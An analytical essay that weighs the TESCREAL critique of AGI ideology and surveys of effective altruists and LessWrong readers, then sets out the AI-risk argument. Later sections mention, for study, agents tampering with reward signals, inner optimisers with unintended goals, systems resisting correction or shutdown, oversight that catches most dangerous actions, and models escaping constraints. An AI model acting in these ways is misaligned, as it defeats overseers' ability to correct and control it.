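According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on writings by leading advocates of AGI, investigative reporting on the money and ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the bundle's seven ideologies share a common ancestry and many members, and that all of them expect either a paradise or an apocalypse. They also found discriminatory attitudes throughout the bundle, and great influence through its billionaire supporters.

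The critics divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second arose with genetic engineering, which might alter people within a single generation and leave the choice to individuals or parents. Torres regards transhumanism as the link. Some eugenicists asked why they should stop at the best possible humans when they could aim for something better than human.

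Gebru expected to find that eugenics had a subtle influence on AI, but she called the link "direct" after reading the first book on AGI, which Goertzel and a collaborator published in 2007. Goertzel wanted to build a "transhuman AGI", and Gebru saw this as the old eugenic hope of creating a superior being.

Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems with a defined task, because engineers can test such systems much as they test a bridge against the load it will carry. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything.

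### How much of this holds up?

Huxley is the best evidence for the link between eugenics and transhumanism, since he named transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's guide says he developed transhumanism while president, but his book containing the word came out two years before he took office. This error does little to weaken the link, because Bell and Taillandier also trace his programme partly to eugenics. Eugenic ideas passed directly into transhumanism through Huxley, and this link is better documented than any between transhumanism and Fedorov.

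Gebru and Torres also found eugenic ideas among later transhumanists. They cite messages from 1996 in which leading members of the extropians' list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks mentioned "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, although he expected other developments to make the problem irrelevant. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people by their expected long-term value. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the system deducted points for an average IQ of 100.

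Eugenicists did great wrong both in ranking people by their supposed worth and in forcing that ranking on them. Most transhumanists reject force, and Max More made this a principle. Torres replies that a liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That could happen without any law if, for example, employers came to expect enhanced workers and parents felt they could not refuse. The habit of ranking people has clearly survived in places, as the scoring system shows, but a pilot scheme and some old messages are too little evidence to show how common it is among the thousands of people who now work on AI.

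The step from transhumanism to AGI is weaker. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper, cites a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others as a source for the goal of human-level machine intelligence. Turing and Good had also discussed such machines long before Goertzel. The dates in the table are another problem, since effective altruism and longtermism got their names only after Hassabis and Legg had begun DeepMind. Torres answers that people who worked on existential risk were longtermists before the word existed. That description fits Bostrom, but it uses the term too loosely.

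Transhumanists did help start the race. Legg had worked for Goertzel, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their investor. But a company can want AGI without any interest in posthumans, because a machine able to do any office job would be worth a fortune. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as a term that companies such as OpenAI revived in the 2010s and made "central to their marketing efforts". Money explains why so many others joined the few people who began early, perhaps for ideological reasons.

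Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes in the movement lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. A better explanation is their own point that developers seldom document or understand the enormous datasets they use. A model trained on prejudiced text can pick up the prejudice regardless of what its makers believe.

The advice to build well-scoped systems does not depend on this history, including Huxley's link to eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes AGI as the field's aim, based on questions about what makes a research goal legitimate and who gets to choose it. The limits of testing are also a serious argument for caution. Testers can check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but good results give little evidence about uses that nobody thought of.

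### The objections

James Hughes, who once urged transhumanists to support government safety measures, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh wrote an early reply to the critics, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They complain that critics treat a complicated set of philosophies as a single toxic, reactionary ideology promoted by a clique in Silicon Valley. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects these philosophies' flaws, and they were still making the case in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

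Gebru and Torres's opponents are right that an account running from eugenicists to billionaires leaves out much of the tradition. Haldane and Bernal were socialists, and FM-2030 thought automation might end capitalism. But this left-wing past does not rule out a link between transhumanism and eugenics, because progressives of the time supported eugenics too. Huxley, for example, was both a liberal internationalist and a eugenicist. The word "conspiracy" is also unfair to Gebru and Torres, who rely mostly on what people published, funded and joined in the open.

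Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delaying it kills people, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose agreement about voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The peasant would need a name for what the two parties share, but sharing that name would not make them one party.

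Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding the rest. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many donate to buy malaria nets. Bostrom belongs to nearly every group, which shows that one person can hold these beliefs together, but not that holding one requires holding the others. David Wood, in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, objects that the label lets critics attribute any member's worst views to all of them.

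Brennan also argues that the dispute with longtermists is really about facts. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever they believe about future generations. This argument holds when the danger is large and near, but not for the very small probabilities that Bostrom was willing to act on, because the case for acting on those depends on the number of future people.

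Brennan criticizes Torres's alternative most harshly. Torres once called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. That is a good question to put to Torres, but it doesn't affect whether the thesis about AGI is correct.

### Torres's replies

Torres answers the objection that the bundle groups enemies together by arguing that both camps imagine a future in which people become digital, live for ever and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres on its *The TESCREAL Bundle* website as saying that the two visions are "more or less identical". This description fits Yudkowsky and many accelerationists well. But the disagreement over probability leads one side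 to ask for a worldwide ban and the other to fight regulation, so it predicts what these people will do better than their shared vision does.

Gebru and Torres had also written that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". In principle, this answers the complaint about guilt by association, though their critics have reason to say that Torres does not always observe the distinction.

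By 2026 Torres had pointed out that other writers describe the same cluster under different names. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) repeats this point from Torres's newsletter. The science journalist Adam Becker calls the cluster "the ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Since several observers have noticed it, the cluster probably exists, but their agreement is much weaker evidence about where it came from or what it causes. Neither name refers to eugenics.

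In *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master*, the novelist Will Self (2026) makes a similar objection to Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's *End Times Fascism*. He accepts that Klein and Taylor have found an important group of people, but says they "have then mistaken their representation of it for its cause". Torres is open to the same criticism. In the encyclopedia article, Torres claims that the framework reveals the "root causes" of the AGI race. Supporting that claim would require showing that the race would have been different without the ideologies.

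### Is it a religion?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to having new bodies there. For Moravec, the corrupt world is biological life, and uploading provides the new body. Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adds digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation to the list of parallels.

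Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) makes the same comparison but also uses physics to argue against the predictions. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thinks that a civilisation must keep using more energy or stagnate. Becker's answer, quoted in Tushnet's *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* (2026), is that at the present rate of growth people would need the output of every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years. (Growth of 2.3 per cent a year multiplies energy use by ten every century, or by 10³⁷ over 3,700 years.) The calculation rules out endless growth regardless of anyone's beliefs. It leaves open whether a machine could cure ageing or kill everyone, since neither would take anything like that much energy.

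The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, prefers to compare AI ambitions with alchemy. Renaissance alchemists promised gold and eternal life, and the emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money on them. Farrell thinks rulers are again listening to such promises. Citing private conversations, he reports that prominent members of the Biden administration expected AI to begin improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips.

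Farrell does not treat the comparison as a refutation. He recalls Max Weber's theory that Calvinists who feared damnation worked and saved so hard that they helped create modern capitalism, and he suggests that a longing for eternal life may likewise have led people to fund real advances in AI. The history of alchemy supports his caution, because the alchemists were right that mercury could be turned into gold, though their method was wrong. American physicists did it in 1941 by bombarding mercury with neutrons, but the gold was radioactive and far too expensive to sell.

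Farrell also doubted in 2025 that current methods would soon lead to self-improving AI. That doubt looked weaker by late 2026, when many people in San Francisco expected self-improving AI within months. People can settle the question by observing what AI systems do.

Fedorov is a useful test of the religion charge because nobody disputes that his ideas were religious. The Conversation describes his philosophy of science as "deeply moral and Christian" and includes the deification of human nature among his aims. His faith explains why he thought the living must raise the dead, but it has no bearing on whether his method would work, since people of any faith or none could recognize or miss the problem of shared particles.

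Religion is only an analogy for Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas, and it has become less accurate over time. Apocalyptic writers assured their readers that God would win, and believers in the Last Judgement do not usually try to prevent it. Yudkowsky was once similarly sure that superintelligence would turn out well, but he gave up that belief and now wants governments to prevent superintelligence by treaty, although he once longed for it.

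Torres says that atheists invented a "secular religion" because they missed the hope that traditional religion had provided. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

A determined critic can also find this pattern in almost any large prediction. Climate science can be told as a story in which humanity sins by burning coal, prophets warn of fire and flood, and repentance brings salvation, but the resemblance doesn't change the evidence that the ice is melting. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own language to twentieth-century theological arguments about whether Christians could build God's kingdom on Earth. If religious ancestry discredited an idea, it would discredit Gebru and Torres's argument too.

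### When does a belief's origin matter?

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which epidemiologists still use because it works. Tsiolkovsky may have worked on rockets because he hoped for immortality, as Hagemeister believes, but engineers could check his equations whatever his motive.

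An idea's origins matter when nobody has checked the idea independently. Someone who learns that they got the date of a battle from a novel has lost their reason for believing it, even though the date may be right. The eugenics charge is most useful in such cases. Galton's followers treated intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of, and many arguments about AI treat it the same way, including Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about self-improving AI. The assumption may be reasonable for machines, but it needs evidence from machines.

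A related assumption is that enough intelligence would solve humanity's worst problems. Jaiswal objects that hunger and war do not persist simply because people lack intelligence, and Tushnet says our key problems are social. A superintelligence might design a better crop but be unable to make a government distribute the food. The hope that it could do both is old, but that is not evidence that it could.

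Origins also matter when people come to a field because they want its claims to be true, because their agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an impartial reader would accept a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. This reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. Someone who wants the claim to be true might accept it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent if it were false, so their acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Ten such people would raise the odds by a factor of 1.7 if they judged independently, but people who have read the same books and posted on the same mailing list do not.

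Transhumanists' belief that superintelligence would defeat death is therefore weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence is stronger evidence that it is dangerous, because he came to fear it despite his own hopes. The agreement of people who were already worried about AI when they joined him adds less. Similarly, agreement with the TESCREAL critique is weaker evidence when it comes from readers who disliked Silicon Valley's billionaires before they had heard of TESCREAL. This applies less to Torres, who spent years as a longtermist before turning against the movement.

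## How much of this inheritance does AI safety still rely on?

If AI safety still depended on the hope of defeating death or settling space, most people who work on it should share that hope. Rough evidence of whether they do comes from surveys of effective altruists, alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky helped found.

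### Longtermism and cryonics in the surveys

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause that effective altruists support. About 25 per cent agreed that the movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, and about 45 per cent disagreed. The respondents guessed that more than 40 per cent of the others would agree.

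The larger EA Survey's team disputed this picture. In its data, more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations gave AI risk and biosecurity a higher priority than global poverty and animal welfare. Some of the gap comes from wording, because the 2024 researchers asked how promising each cause was, so people could rate them all highly, while the EA Survey team asked which causes deserved priority. The team also cautioned that longtermism may not divide the two groups, since people who put AI first may weigh some kinds of evidence differently.

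LessWrong readers were divided too. In 2023, 461 of them rated how longtermist they were on a scale from one to seven, and the average was almost exactly four.

LessWrong users are much more unusual in their attitude to death. In 2016, 47 of the 2,565 people who answered the forum's survey had signed up to be frozen or were finishing the paperwork, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. That is less than 2 per cent, but only about 2,500 people worldwide, or one in three million, had signed up. In 2024 the share was 5 per cent of a much smaller sample (13 people out of 262), and another 66 said they would like to sign up. The typical respondent that year put the chance that someone now alive would reach the age of a thousand at 25 per cent.

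People can sign up for cryonics without much confidence that it will work. *Cryonics p(success) estimates* reports that in 2023, people who had signed up typically put the chance of revival at 17.5 per cent, while those who meant to sign up but had not got round to it put it at 30 per cent. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports a similar pattern in 2012, when a sixth of the forum's veterans had signed up and none of the newcomers had, although the veterans were more doubtful. Most of those who signed up seem to have accepted Ettinger's wager, which needs only a modest chance of success. Other readers were tired of the subject, and in 2016 one in seven of those who answered a question about the forum's interest in cryonics called it a major frustration.

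LessWrong readers are therefore still far more transhumanist than the public. But the samples are small and self-selected, and only about a quarter of the 2024 respondents considered themselves members of the alignment community. The figures also don't establish whether a belief in cryonics contributes to anyone's worry about AI.

### Who counts as AI safety?

Studies of the field reach very different conclusions, mainly because they count different people. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) described AI safety as a young research community whose defining danger was extinction, much as inequality was for fairness researchers. Its members forecast the capabilities of future systems and tried to align those systems with human values. They had no conference of their own and drew interest from philanthropists concerned with existential risk.

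In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this community forms its knowledge and argued that its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who post there, and then enter a competition that some of the same people judge. The student could come away well informed, but would meet few people with a reason to question the shared assumptions. Some alignment researchers made similar criticisms in written answers to the 2024 survey, complaining that their field was small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. More than 55 per cent of respondents wanted it to draw on more disciplines.

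Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that AI safety research covers much more than existential risk. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation. They sorted these into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples that make a system worse at classifying images. Papers that directly discussed existential risk made up only part of the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They worried that an existential framing would put off people who would support the safety measures but reject the prediction of extinction.

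Their review shows that a researcher can do useful safety work without any view about extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the people who do fear extinction. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe publishes much of its work. It also included terms such as "robust", which engineers used long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so many of the papers it found never drew on transhumanism.

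### Testing the argument

Even if everyone who feared AI had signed up to be frozen, their argument might not need cryonics. The way to find out is to set out the argument and look for the step where immortality or space comes in. A common version now runs as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming much more capable.
2. Training does not reliably give them the goals that their developers intend.
3. Systems can misjudge situations that differ from the ones they were trained on.
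4. If a far more capable system failed in these ways, people might be unable to stop it or undo the harm.

If all four are true, companies that keep building more capable systems without better methods are risking a catastrophe.

Expectations about the first step have risen quickly. In the 2024 survey, most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years. By late 2026, Teslo found that many people in San Francisco expected AI systems to start improving themselves within months. These are only forecasts, and people who build AI have reasons to overrate it. But the argument doesn't depend on their dates, only on capabilities continuing to grow, which the companies are working to achieve.

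The research that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed supports the second step. Developers may specify a reward badly and get behaviour they did not want. An agent may tamper with its reward signal instead of doing the task. Training may also create a second optimiser inside the system with a different goal from the intended one. Some of this work is theoretical, so it shows what could go wrong more than how often it does. Researchers have proposed many remedies, but the ones they have tested often lack rigorous guarantees. About a tenth of the papers presented algorithms with proofs, often without testing them. Methods developed since the review's search ended may be better.

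Misjudgement is better documented. The reviewed papers cover failures caused by noisy data, by conditions unlike the training data, and by attackers who deliberately alter an input. A system can make these mistakes without any harmful aim. The review also found relatively little real-world testing of robots, so good behaviour in simulation is limited evidence of how they will behave outside it.

Nobody has observed a failure that people could not repair, so the fourth step rests on reasoning from smaller failures. People can easily switch off a program that mislabels images. A system able to plan ahead might resist correction because, as Yudkowsky argued, it would judge any change by the goals it already had. A sceptic can still answer that safeguards will improve as fast as capabilities do.

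None of these four steps mentions immortality or space. A woman who is content to die at eighty, thinks Mars should be left alone and feels no duty to create future people can accept them all. The conclusion gives her a reason to act because she does not want her neighbours to die. Proof that cryonics could never work would not change any of the evidence above. If the astronomical waste argument is right, extinction would be a greater loss, but no more likely.

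Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, locate the main disagreement in the same place. They describe a stereotype in which people who work on alignment follow longtermism and people who work on AI ethics reject it. They think one of the real differences is how likely each group thinks an uncontrollable AI is. They also report that some people answer critics of the field's ideology by arguing that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed. The premises support this reply, though people's wider values still affect how much they would give up to reduce the risk.

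### Is humanity one agent?

Some assumptions can survive without being stated. Writers on AI risk often say that humanity must decide what it wants, or must align AI with its values, as though eight billion people were a single person. Bristow and colleagues object that the word "alignment" suggests two well-defined things that engineers only have to line up. It leaves open whether a system should follow what people say they want, what they choose or what is good for them, and how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

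Combining them may be impossible even when everyone's wishes are clear. Suppose three equally large groups vote on whether to build superintelligence now, later or never:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seriously ill | Now | Later | Never |
| Young parents | Later | Never | Now |
| People who oppose it on principle | Never | Now | Later |

The opponents put "later" last because, if superintelligence has to come, they would rather face it themselves than leave it to their children. Two of the three groups prefer now to later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now. Whichever option the voters choose, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Even a superintelligence could not work out from these votes which option humanity wants.

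Fedorov avoided the difficulty by giving everyone the same task and trusting love to make them willing. Bostrom's solution is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the highest level, which might be an AI system that could enforce treaties everywhere. Bell and Taillandier explain that it need not be a world government, and that Bostrom expected beings more competent than present humans to design it to serve every party with a say in its construction, a condition that doesn't protect anyone without a say. Bostrom had also argued in 2002 that preventing human extinction could justify violating a country's sovereignty, and he acknowledged Drexler's *Engines of Creation* as a forerunner. Bostrom's documented source is therefore the American enthusiasts for space and nanotechnology, not Fedorov.

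Bell and Taillandier see a wider habit here, which they call vanguardism. Socialist and liberal transhumanists alike gave scientific or economic elites a vital role in identifying and pursuing humanity's priorities. Haldane thought biologists alone could remake life. In a 2020 paper, Bostrom and two colleagues wanted governments to ensure that "the right experts are selected, listened to, and understood". Goertzel, himself a transhumanist, criticised such thinking in 2015 as "AI vanguardism".

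Fedorov fits this pattern badly because he wanted peasants to become researchers. Tsiolkovsky, who envisioned a president chosen by science, is a much closer match. Bostrom is more moderate than either. He wanted people to share the benefits of superintelligence fairly and kept a place for existing states and for people with different values.

The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on treating humanity as one agent. Part of the danger comes from rivalry between companies and countries that each fear falling behind. A treaty to limit AI doesn't depend on it either, since governments that want different futures can still agree not to build a particular kind of system. A singleton, meaning a single authority over the whole world, would require much more agreement, because somebody would have to decide what it does after the danger has passed.

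Vanguardism survives more clearly in how decisions about AI are made now, with a few company heads settling how long to delay a model and how much risk is acceptable. Engineers know more than most people about whether a system is likely to fail, but they can't work out from that how much danger other people should accept, or for what benefit. The 2024 survey gives a small reason for caution, because effective altruists badly misjudged how many of their own colleagues favoured longtermist causes, and they would find it much harder to know what everyone else wants.

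### Must people control everything powerful?

Fedorov wanted people to regulate the whole of nature, and discussions of AI can sound similar. Researchers have long called their central difficulty the "control problem", and Andrus and colleagues note that the field hoped to build "provably beneficial" machines. This language could be read as applying the old ambition to master nature to AI.

Engineering is a likelier source. Bristow and colleagues trace alignment research to control theory problems from the mid-twentieth century, when Wiener was writing. Control theory studies how to keep a system close to a desired state. An autopilot, for example, repeatedly measures how far an aircraft has drifted off course and moves the controls to reduce the error. The autopilot doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it corrects errors faster than they grow.

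Some people demand almost complete control over a superintelligence because they believe that some failures will be beyond repair. Suppose an overseer catches 99 per cent of the dangerous things that a system tries to do. This is a good record if people can repair the damage from the rest. But if a single miss would be fatal, the chance of surviving a hundred independent attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Anyone who doubts that some failures will be irreparable can settle for ordinary safety engineering, with monitors, limits and the expectation that some things will go wrong.

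Some researchers have also aimed for less than mastery. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review includes work on corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible system need not share every human value, because people could fix its mistakes as they found them. The 2024 survey asked alignment researchers whether their work was fundamentally about control or coexistence with AI, so the assumption of mastery is at least open to question within the field. Women were slightly less likely than men to choose control, but men outnumbered them nine to one.

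Full control would also be dangerous, since a machine that always obeys will obey a tyrant. Fedorov did not have to worry about this because he expected all of humanity to regulate nature together. Without that unity, "human control" means control by particular people. When Altman and Brockman write that people must stay in control of the future, a citizen with no influence over OpenAI may reasonably ask which people they mean.

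### Concern outside the lineage

Fear of AI has spread far beyond the people who could have inherited it from the extropians. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

The poll adds little independent evidence that AI is dangerous, because it counts people who are only somewhat concerned, and many of them may have picked up the idea from films, the news or Musk. It does show that people can adopt the fear without the hopes that once came with it, as millions evidently have.

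The Chinese Communist Party has even less connection to a Californian mailing list. In November 2026, its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

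Some of the vocabulary has clearly reached China, since the intelligence explosion was I. J. Good's idea. Party theorists also have their own reasons to dislike anything that escapes control, and an essay in *Qiushi* is not yet a policy. Still, the essay's warning is about what AI systems have begun to do and might do next, and a reader in Beijing can judge that warning without having heard of Fedorov, Max More or Bostrom.
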